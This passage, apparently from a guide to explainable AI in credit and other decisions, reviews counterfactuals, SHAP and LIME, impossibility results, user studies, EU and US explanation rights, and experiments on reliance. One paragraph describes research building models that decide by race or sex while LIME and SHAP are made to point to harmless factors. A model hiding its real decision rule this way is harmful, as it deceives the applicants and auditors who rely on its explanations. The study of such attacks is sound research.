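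A counterfactual leaves out a lot. This one omits income, although income matters to the model. It assumes that she can reduce her debt while her income stays the same, and that the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, because the person may not be able to make the smallest change.

They also warn against using a counterfactual to clear a model of discrimination. In the law school example, Black students' counterfactuals changed both their exam result and their race to reach the average score, which is evidence that race affected the prediction. The same model's counterfactuals for white students never included race. Similarly, an applicant whose letter lists only debt cannot tell from it whether the model uses her sex or her address.

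A lender can also explain a refusal by searching its files for similar earlier applicants and reporting what happened to them. The most useful pair is probably a refused applicant and an approved one who are nearly alike. If the lender approved an earlier applicant with the same income and a typical debt, that person is a counterfactual who actually existed, so the explanation cannot contain an impossible value such as a grade average below zero.

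Explaining a decision by showing similar cases has the same weakness as using counterfactuals, because somebody has to define "similar". A lender might show a refused applicant five other people with large debts who were also refused. This makes the refusal look consistent, but under a different measure of similarity, the five closest cases might have been approved. The cases may also have played no part in the decision, unless it came from a prototype model, which decides by comparing a new case with stored examples. People can judge for themselves whether photographs are alike, but with rows of financial data they mostly have to trust the lender, and privacy limits how much of another customer's file the lender can show.

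### Different methods, different reasons

SHAP and LIME gave different numbers for income in the loan example, and the same happens with real data. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same output. They minded when the methods disagreed about the most important factors, their order, or whether a factor counted for or against the output, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

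Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On a dataset of criminal defendants with only seven factors per person, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 factors, and severely on news texts, where every word is a factor. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches (a correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

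Experts had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. When the researchers showed pairs of them to people who worked with explanation methods, in 86% of answers the participants either relied on a rule of thumb, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the methods to answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, sorts the methods by choices such as what it means for a factor to be absent and what the case is compared with. In the loan example, suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who have her debt and a typical income. The starting score is then 0.40, debt gets 0 because it does not change, and income gets −0.10. The refusal is now attributed entirely to her income, although the model and its decision are the same and the arithmetic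 is correct.

One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model itself so that different explanation methods give more similar results. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, as in the loan example, where SHAP and the equally weighted version of LIME both give income a value of 0.

### Explanations from someone with an interest in the result

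Data scientists who get conflicting explanations want to find the right one, but a lender facing a possible complaint may not. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, such as developers looking for faults in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. The bank chooses the method, the reference and the settings. Because many explanations are defensible, it can pick the one that suits it without saying anything false, and the customer cannot detect this.

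Some explanations hide the rule a model actually uses. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex, including one on the German credit data, and showed that LIME and SHAP could be made to point to harmless factors instead. Other researchers have proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but a defence only helps if someone independent applies it. Applicants can't do this themselves because they receive a letter and have no access to the model.

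Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outside examiner could fix this by testing the explanations, because the examiner could at most establish that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the decisions directly, for example by changing applicants' details and seeing who gets approved. This seems correct for a complaint about discrimination. Their objection matters less for an applicant who accepts the lender's rule and only wants to pass next time, because she can check a counterfactual by making the changes it describes and reapplying, though this may take a lot of time and money.

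### What attributions cannot tell even when everyone is honest

Suppose the same woman applies to a second lender, whose model ignores her income completely.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Typical income, typical debt | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Her income, typical debt | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Typical income, her debt | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Her income, her debt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of income | 0 | 0 |
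| Shapley value of debt | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The two letters would be identical, so she could not tell from them which lender cares about her income.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties. The values add up to the difference between the output and the reference, and when a model adds up separate effects, each factor gets the value it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

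The theorem is about someone who uses an attribution to choose between two possibilities, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Whatever rule this person follows, its guaranteed success rates in the two situations cannot add up to more than 100%, which a coin toss already achieves with 50% in each. If a rule is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time when more income raises the score, its guaranteed success rate when more income lowers it is at most 20%.

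The proof works because these methods mix the model's behaviour for people similar to the applicant with its behaviour for people very different from her. One can keep the scores of similar people fixed and change the scores of the others until her attribution takes any value. This is possible with neural networks because they are flexible enough. Attributions do work for models that only add up weighted inputs, which lack that flexibility.

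Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the worst case is common in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of several real datasets and tested whether people could tell from the attributions if raising a factor would help, and if the model was sensitive to that factor at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both questions. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did better on images.

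Practitioners do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers made the "income: 0" mistake, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement "had no effect" on the survival result.

The recommended alternative is to decide on the question first and then run the model many times to answer it. For the loan, this took four runs. But only the lender can run the model, so applicants depend on the lender to ask the right questions.

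*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related failure in very simple functions with a single group of correlated factors, and suggests scoring groups of factors instead of individual factors. A letter to the applicant would then say that her income and debt together lowered her score by 0.20, which is less precise than giving separate figures but considerably less misleading.

Correlated factors cause a further problem when a lender retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of income and the ratio of debt to income, which carry much of the same information. Two training runs on the same data can produce equally good models, one relying more on income and the other on the ratio. A ranking that is complete (it puts one of the two factors first) and stable (it stays the same for both models) can't also be faithful, because it must be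 wrong about one of the models. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting a tie between factors whose order keeps changing. This is sensible for a lender that wants to know which factors matter in its data. It helps an applicant less, because only one of those models refused her. The theorem also concerns the ranking of factors across a whole model, so it doesn't determine which factor ranked first in a single refusal.

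### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded from problems like these that lenders and courts should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. In her 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she argues that an added explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model nine times out of ten, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person has no way of knowing.

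Rudin's second argument is that a carefully built readable model usually predicts about as well as a black box when the inputs are meaningful columns of data, such as income or previous convictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. COMPAS is a trade secret and can draw on more than a hundred items of information, but a few rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate. She expects similar results elsewhere because, if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She would therefore not allow a black box in high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs as well.

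Readable models include points tables, decision trees (a series of yes-or-no questions) and short lists of rules. A simple points table can miss the combined effect of two factors. In the loan example, a table that adds 0.10 for the applicant's income and subtracts 0.10 for her debt gives her 0.50, so it would approve someone the black box refuses. To match the black box, the table needs another line that subtracts 0.20 if both income and debt are high. One extra line is easy to read, but 20 factors make 190 pairs, and a table with 190 extra lines is no longer readable. Rudin's claim assumes that few of those lines are needed, which a lender can test by building both models and comparing them.

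Krishna and colleagues give the usual justification for explaining black boxes: complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones. This is hard to deny for photographs and free text. Ribeiro and colleagues had argued earlier that even a model that adds up weighted factors is not understandable if hundreds of factors contribute.

Another reply is that readable models may not help the people who read them. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly readable models made people less able to notice and correct the model's mistakes. Similarly, Xuan and colleagues found that half of their participants misjudged a statement about a model they had been given in full. These results suggest that readability is not enough, but they are not a reason to prefer a black box, since a journalist or lawyer can check a readable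 rule on the applicant's behalf.

Rudin relies on there being many equally good models, but being able to read one of them doesn't explain why it was chosen over the others. According to Caraker and colleagues, the instability is most extreme in Lasso, a standard way of building short, readable formulas, which tends to keep one of two correlated factors and drop the other. An applicant can fully understand such a formula and still not know why it includes income and not the debt ratio, or that an equally accurate formula would have approved her.

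For a lender that uses a modest number of factors, Rudin's position still looks right. Bordt and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion by a different argument. They argue that if society does not want lenders to have any discretion over how they explain their decisions, the only solution is to forbid black-box models.

### What novices did with these methods

The most encouraging results with lay people come from an old study by Ribeiro and colleagues. They recruited online workers who knew a little about religion but had no particular knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of two programs that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One program scored higher on the test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on incidental words such as "Posting". Most workers picked the program that did better on the new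 pages. In a second experiment, similar workers crossed out words that seemed irrelevant, and the worse program improved a good deal after three rounds, which averaged under four minutes each.

A better-known test from the same work used a deliberately bad program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing heatmap-like explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted the program, and afterwards only 3 did. This result needs more caution, because the participants were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and nobody checked whether a second look at the same pictures without explanations would also have lowered their trust.

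More recently, in *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues added three of these methods to DashAI, a tool that lets beginners build models without programming. One was SHAP. The other two describe a model as a whole. One charts how the model's average output changes with one factor, and the other measures how much its accuracy drops when one factor's values are shuffled. In a test with 20 people, some new to machine learning and some expert, at least 80% succeeded at each task. The novices found the explanations useful, accurate and trustworthy, while the experts had more doubts about whether they were sufficient and complete.

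This study had only 20 participants, but the pattern is a little worrying. The people least able to spot a misleading attribution were the most satisfied with it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, many people felt they understood even when the explanation had taught them almost nothing. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, judge that explanations added after the fact often fail to be accessible or meaningful to non-experts.

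The two sets of results may differ because people had to do different things. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, so Ribeiro's workers could use their own knowledge to judge the program. A person who reads "income: 0" has no such knowledge to use. She would need to know what a Shapley value is, and which reference the lender chose, before she could suspect that the number doesn't mean what it seems to.

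## Making an explanation usable by the person who receives it

A lender that sends a refused applicant the explanation "Income: 0. Debt: −0.20" has told her something correct that she can't use, and more precise figures would not help. To write a better letter, the lender needs to know what people expect when they ask for a reason.

### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He argued that the people who know a model best are poor judges of what helps a lay user. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and identified findings he thought AI researchers had missed.

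People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Miller imagines a program that labels pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. If a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, a good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. That answer doesn't help someone who asks why the program didn't label it an octopus, because an octopus also has eight. That person needs to know that the program only labels arthropods. *Explainable AI* (2017), a related paper, adds that such questions are often easier to answer than a plain "why", because the explainer only has to know how two cases differ, not every cause of the result.

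People want one or two causes and rarely expect a complete list, and biases influence which causes they pick. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so a statistical pattern explains little to them unless someone adds a reason for it. They also treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer considers what they already believe.

All this describes how people explain things to each other. Miller expects it to apply to AI too because people tend to attribute human traits to machines, but his survey did not test that. Philosophers also disagree about how much the contrast matters. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites one of them, Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for the contrast anyway. The paper still favours contrastive explanations for people affected by a decision, because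 comparing two cases is simpler than explaining an entire model.

### Rewriting a refusal letter

The applicant's line of figures implicitly compares her with the lender's reference applicant, whom she has never heard of. She is more likely to be comparing herself with a colleague who earns the same and got the loan, or her result with the outcome she expected given her good income. These comparisons need different answers. If the colleague has a typical debt, the whole difference between them is her debt. If she expected her income to get her the loan, she needs to know that this model counts a high income against people whose debts are as large as hers.

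Suppose the applicant earns €60,000 and owes €30,000, while the typical figures are €40,000 and €12,000. The lender has run the model with debts between €12,000 and €30,000 and found that she would pass at €18,000. Its letter to her should start with debt, because lowering her debt would have changed the result and a typical income would not. Choosing what to emphasize also lets the lender leave out embarrassing factors, so the letter should still mention every factor the model used, which is easy when there are only two.

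The lender might add that people with debts like hers fail to repay more often. By Miller's account, this would satisfy her only if it came with a cause, which the lender may not know because the model only found a pattern in old loans. The lender can truthfully say which of her figures led to the refusal, but it should not invent a reason why people with those figures fail to repay.

A letter that follows these points could read:

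> We refused your application because you have debts of €30,000. We would have approved it if you had the same income and debts of €18,000 or less. We also used your income, which would raise your score if your debts were typical but lowers it with debts as large as yours. A typical income would not have changed our decision. You can call us if either figure is wrong or if you want to know what another change would do. We may change our rules before you apply again.

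The last three sentences do much of what a conversation would. They answer a question she is likely to have, invite others and warn her not to read the letter as a promise. The warning seems worthwhile because most participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment drew unsupported conclusions from counterfactual explanations.

### Letting people ask questions

If Miller is right about conversation, people should learn more when they can choose what to ask. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, tested this in April 2024 on 200 people from an online panel. A model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group received a report with all the available explanations. The other group chose questions from a list, such as what would happen if only one attribute changed, and read the answers one at a time in a chat window.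 Everyone first guessed the outcome for ten cases, then studied ten variations of them with explanations, and finally predicted what the model would do with the original ten.

The people who chose their own questions predicted the model's behavior better (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a random person from this group would outperform a random person from the other about 65% of the time, a moderate advantage. The two groups did not differ in how well they thought they understood the model or in how confident they were, so their self-ratings did not reflect the improvement.

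The people who predicted best typically asked which attributes mattered most and then tried changing individual ones, while those who predicted worst more often started by changing attributes. Across the group, asking about individual attributes correlated with understanding (0.51), though perhaps only because diligent people both ask more questions and predict better. Oddly, both the best and the worst predictors rated the answers about changing one attribute as the least useful.

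These results come from only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues had added a meaningless attribute called "Work Life Balance" and excluded people who used it to justify their predictions. They meant this as an attention check, but it would also remove people who paid attention and misunderstood. The questions were fixed in advance, so the study provides little evidence about a chatbot that generates its own wording.

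In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave lay people more questions to choose from and the harder task of deciding whether a public agency should use an AI system at all. The system was the AMS algorithm, which the Austrian employment agency commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The agency put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections and never used it live. The researchers printed 36 questions with short answers on separate sheets. The questions covered the data, the calculation, how staff would use the system and why the agency wanted it. Participants started with four sheets and could ask for any of the others.

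Twelve people worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. They first answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, such as whether he could appeal and whether his chances were high, medium or low. People working alone got roughly three right on average, and people in groups got two. Several people working alone also worked out Harald's exact score, which no group did. The gap may partly reflect education, because 11 of the 12 people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of those in groups. However, Schmude and colleagues mention one group, mostly graduates, that tried the calculation and failed.

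Groups were better than people working alone at finding things to argue about. One group of counsellors and managers noticed that the system gave a 30% chance to a woman with a degree who wanted an IT job, and 52% to a man with only compulsory schooling who worked in cleaning. They also saw that she lost points for the district she lived in. Those working alone often said they missed hearing other views.

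The two groups made up mainly of job-seekers, the people such a system would score, had the most trouble. Some gave up, and one compared the sheets to letters from a court, saying, "I understand every single word, but I don't understand the context." The question format did not help when the texts were too difficult. Participants asked most often for sheets about context, such as the political background and whether job-seekers could contest a result, which feature attributions do not cover.

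About half of the 43 participants rated their understanding the same before and after. One who rated it "good" both times said the second "good" was much better informed. People seem to judge their understanding against what they know there is to learn, which is another reason to distrust self-ratings.

### Words, numbers and the reader's background

A lender could also put a model's reasoning into sentences. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín did this for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of factors linked by probabilities, in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*. When someone enters a known fact, the network updates the probabilities of everything connected to it. In one example, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. Entering these facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%.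 The verbal explanation described, step by step, how the brakes made a mild accident more likely, the medical costs made a severe one more likely, and together they pointed slightly towards severe damage.

Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because everyone saw the prediction first without an explanation and then with one, and the study measured only opinions, since nobody had to predict anything. The researchers analysed 88 of the 124 participants. They excluded 25 for getting fewer than four out of five questions right in a quiz on how these networks work, so the results leave out many of the people most likely to struggle.

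The written comments are more informative. Participants asked where the starting probabilities came from and why the explanation followed one path and not another. Some noticed that words such as "weakly" did not seem to match the changes in the diagram. Many wanted to know how much each fact had contributed. This seems to conflict with Miller's view that probabilities matter little to people, though the numbers participants wanted may not help them.

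Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, found that numbers can impress people who don't understand them. They showed 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no AI background videos of three robots fetching food across a field of boulders and a river of lava. The robots took the same steps, but one gave reasons for its moves in sentences, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed its calculated ratings of the possible moves as unlabelled numbers.

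Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, but they differed on the other two. People without AI training found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers and had more confidence in the robot that made announcements, but they did not rank it as more intelligent. One wrote of the numbers, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." The AI students also found the announcements easier to understand, yet they ranked the robot that displayed numbers as the more intelligent of the two. Some thought they could use the numbers to find faults, although the numbers did not show why one move was better than another.

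A lender that tests its letter on its own data scientists may therefore get a misleading result, and printing "0.30" without explaining it could make a refusal look better founded than it is. Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, so their study can't show who understood the robots best. Explanations in fluent sentences can also mislead. In their study, a separate program wrote the popular robot's reasons. It was designed to produce plausible ones, like a person thinking aloud, and nothing guaranteed that they matched the robot's calculation.

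### What EU law requires after a score

Lenders have little reason to write good letters explaining their decisions if nobody can demand them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. For years it was unclear what this meant in practice.

The case that clarified it concerned an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, who wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received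 for each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. He also wanted it to provide a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the agency's answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must let them see which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

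The Court reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest such a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the lender's rewritten letter comes close to what the Court described, although the Court did not make that form compulsory.

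The ruling helps people understand an explanation more than it helps them check it. CK could have recalculated her own score from the expert's list, while a short explanation requires her to trust the agency. The words "actually applied" offer some protection, because a company that explains a calculation it did not perform has arguably not complied. However, she would usually need a regulator or a court to discover this.

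The right also covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, so a company may reply that an employee made the final decision. An earlier ruling weakens that defence for scores. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court treated the credit score itself as the automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer.

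### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a second right to an explanation. It lets people ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right can cover decisions in which a person took a real part, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

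Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment postponed the obligations for systems of this type to 2 December 2027. It is unsettled whether Article 86 was also postponed.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading the right already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until they take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to the high-risk systems themselves, which fits that argument better. The first reading seems somewhat stronger, because the postponed sections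 do not include Article 86 and the amendment could have named it. Until a court decides, an applicant can cite Article 86 but should rely on the GDPR.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American law has required lenders to explain refusals for much longer, whether a person or a model makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that it refused her under its internal policies.

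The notice can still tell the applicant little. The official commentary on the regulation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The commentary also lets lenders identify the main reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can produce different lists. The woman with the €30,000 debt might receive a notice that names her debts as the reason, but the lender would not have to tell her that €18,000 would have been low enough.

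If a lender relied on a credit report to refuse an application, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors. If the refusal came from a wrong figure, this may be more useful to the applicant than an explanation of the model.

### Making a request

In the EU, an applicant should write both to the company that refused her and to any agency that scored her. CK's phone operator refused the contract, but Dun & Bradstreet had done the scoring and had the information. If the applicant doesn't know whether there was an agency, she can ask the company that refused her. Companies normally have one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. She can ask for:

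1. the personal data they used, with the actual values, their source and the resulting score;
2. how they used these data to reach the result, in plain language;
3. which changes in the data would have led to a different result, and by how much each figure would have to change;
4. whether anyone reviewed the decision, and how far that person relied on the score;
5. a review by a person, if she wants to contest the decision.

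Access to one's own data matters even if the explanation is poor. The Court treats it as a separate right, and anyone can spot a wrong income or somebody else's debt without understanding the model.

An adequate explanation to a refused applicant is specific to her. It identifies the data that affected the decision, gives the values the company had for her, and describes how they led to the refusal in terms she could repeat to someone else. If the same letter could have gone to any other refused applicant, it probably explains the company's general practice rather than the decision about her.

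| Evasive answer | What is missing | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach the required score." | Any reason for the score | Ask which data lowered it, and by how much they would have to change |
| "We gave your data equal weighting." | How the data led to this result. CK received this answer, and an Austrian court found it insufficient | Ask for an explanation of the score that the company actually used |
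| Ten pages of formulas | An explanation that she can understand | Cite the 2025 ruling, which rejects this |
| "An employee made the final decision." | How much the employee relied on the score | Ask what else the employee considered, and cite the SCHUFA ruling |
| "Our method is a trade secret." | A decision on the secrecy claim by someone independent | Ask the company to submit the material to the data protection authority or a court |

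Companies used to end many requests by claiming trade secrecy. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company may still claim secrecy, or object that an answer would reveal other customers' data. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Depending on the case, that may be everything, a part or very little, but the Court ruled out refusing all information.

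This procedure also addresses an objection by Bordt and colleagues that customers can't tell whether a bank has picked a convenient explanation. The customer still can't tell, but a judge who sees the formula and other people's scores might be able to. Getting that far takes persistence. CK won a final judgment against the agency in October 2019, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce it. After the EU Court ruled in February 2025, her case went back to the Vienna court, which still had to decide exactly what the agency must tell her.

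## Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines can be taken together gets an explanation before deciding, so it can change what they do, whereas a refused loan applicant gets one only after the lender has decided. Prediction tests can't show whether an explanation improves the person's decision, because someone may understand a system and still follow its wrong advice, or not understand it and still know when to call a pharmacist. To measure whether decisions improve, researchers have to give people decisions to make and count the mistakes.

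The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, describes two failures, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Urging people to trust an AI more will usually reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and urging caution does the reverse. Reducing both requires people to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

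### How a better score can hide more harm

Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot whether a pair of medicines is safe to combine, and it tells all of them yes. Each person then either takes the medicines or calls a pharmacist first. The chatbot is right for 80 people and wrong for 20. Without an explanation, 70% of each group follow the advice. With a fluent explanation, 90% of each group do.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
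|---|---|---|
| AI right, person takes the medicines | 56 | 72 |
| AI right, person calls unnecessarily | 24 | 8 |
| AI wrong, person takes the medicines | 14 | 18 |
| AI wrong, person calls and avoids harm | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 74 |

With explanations, people make 16 fewer unnecessary phone calls, but four more of them take a dangerous combination. They have not become better at noticing wrong answers, yet the chatbot's maker could truthfully report that explanations improved decisions by 12 percentage points.

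The same thing happens with any yes-or-no decision if people follow right and wrong advice equally often. If *a* is the share of advice that is right and *f* is the share that people follow, then:

$$\text{share of correct decisions}=a f+(1-a)(1-f)$$

This goes up with *f* whenever the AI is right more than half the time. People who always followed the chatbot's advice would score 80 out of 100 and catch none of its mistakes.

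Some real explanations have produced this kind of trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples made more use of correct advice than people who saw only feature-based ones. But when the advice was wrong, they were less likely than people who got no explanation to stick to their own correct answer. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, and the second could be anything from 1% to about 25%.

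Researchers can measure reliance more directly by asking people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies switching from a right answer to wrong advice as over-reliance, and keeping the right answer as correct. If the first answer was wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct and staying is a missed chance. When the first answer agrees with the advice, researchers can't measure reliance, because the person would probably have given that answer anyway.

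### An experiment with used-car buyers

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested explanations on 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers or appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time, according to three independent car experts.

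All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Half also saw two partial verdicts from the AI, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Half of each group also got short written explanations. The table shows the outcomes per 100 decisions, with small differences from rounding.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected right advice | Followed wrong advice | Corrected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
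|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
| Overall verdict, explained | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| Overall and partial verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| Overall and partial verdicts, explained | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points for those who also saw the partial verdicts. Mishra and colleagues call this share "appropriate reliance", but it can rise simply because people agree with the advice more often, as in the medicines example, so they also looked at right and wrong advice separately. With explanations, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

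Most of the gain therefore seems to come from people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. Other scholars have called this pattern the blind-adherence paradox. Even the best group scored only 66.9%, while someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have scored 75%.

The gain is also uncertain. It is statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, but borderline on a test that also allows for harm. Participants saw the advice before giving their own answer, so nobody can tell how often they followed it and how often they already agreed. They also never learned which prices were too high.

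More worryingly, when both partial verdicts agreed with the overall verdict, showing them cut the share of wrong advice that people corrected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not its partial verdicts agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust the advice more. All the verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share the same mistakes. When the partial verdicts disagreed, which people might have taken as a warning, showing them made no difference.

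Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants learned how the AI had reached its advice but got no new evidence about the car. Another 2026 study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, fits this idea. People who said they relied more on an AI also used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. This is only a correlation, and people who distrust an AI may be more likely to check the evidence.

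### The average effect of explanations

One experiment on car prices can't show how explanations affect decisions in general. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise results. All the studies used tasks with right and wrong answers, and he excluded studies in which people had to predict a model's output.

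Haag measured performance by the share of decisions that people got right, and expressed the gap between groups as a standardised difference:

$$\text{standardised difference}=\frac{\text{average score with explanations}-\text{average score without}}{\text{typical spread of scores between people}}$$

The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical person's score is from the average. In the used-car experiment it was 11.5 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.52 would be about six more correct decisions per hundred, and a difference of 0.09 would be about one more.

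| Comparison | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI without | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
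| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

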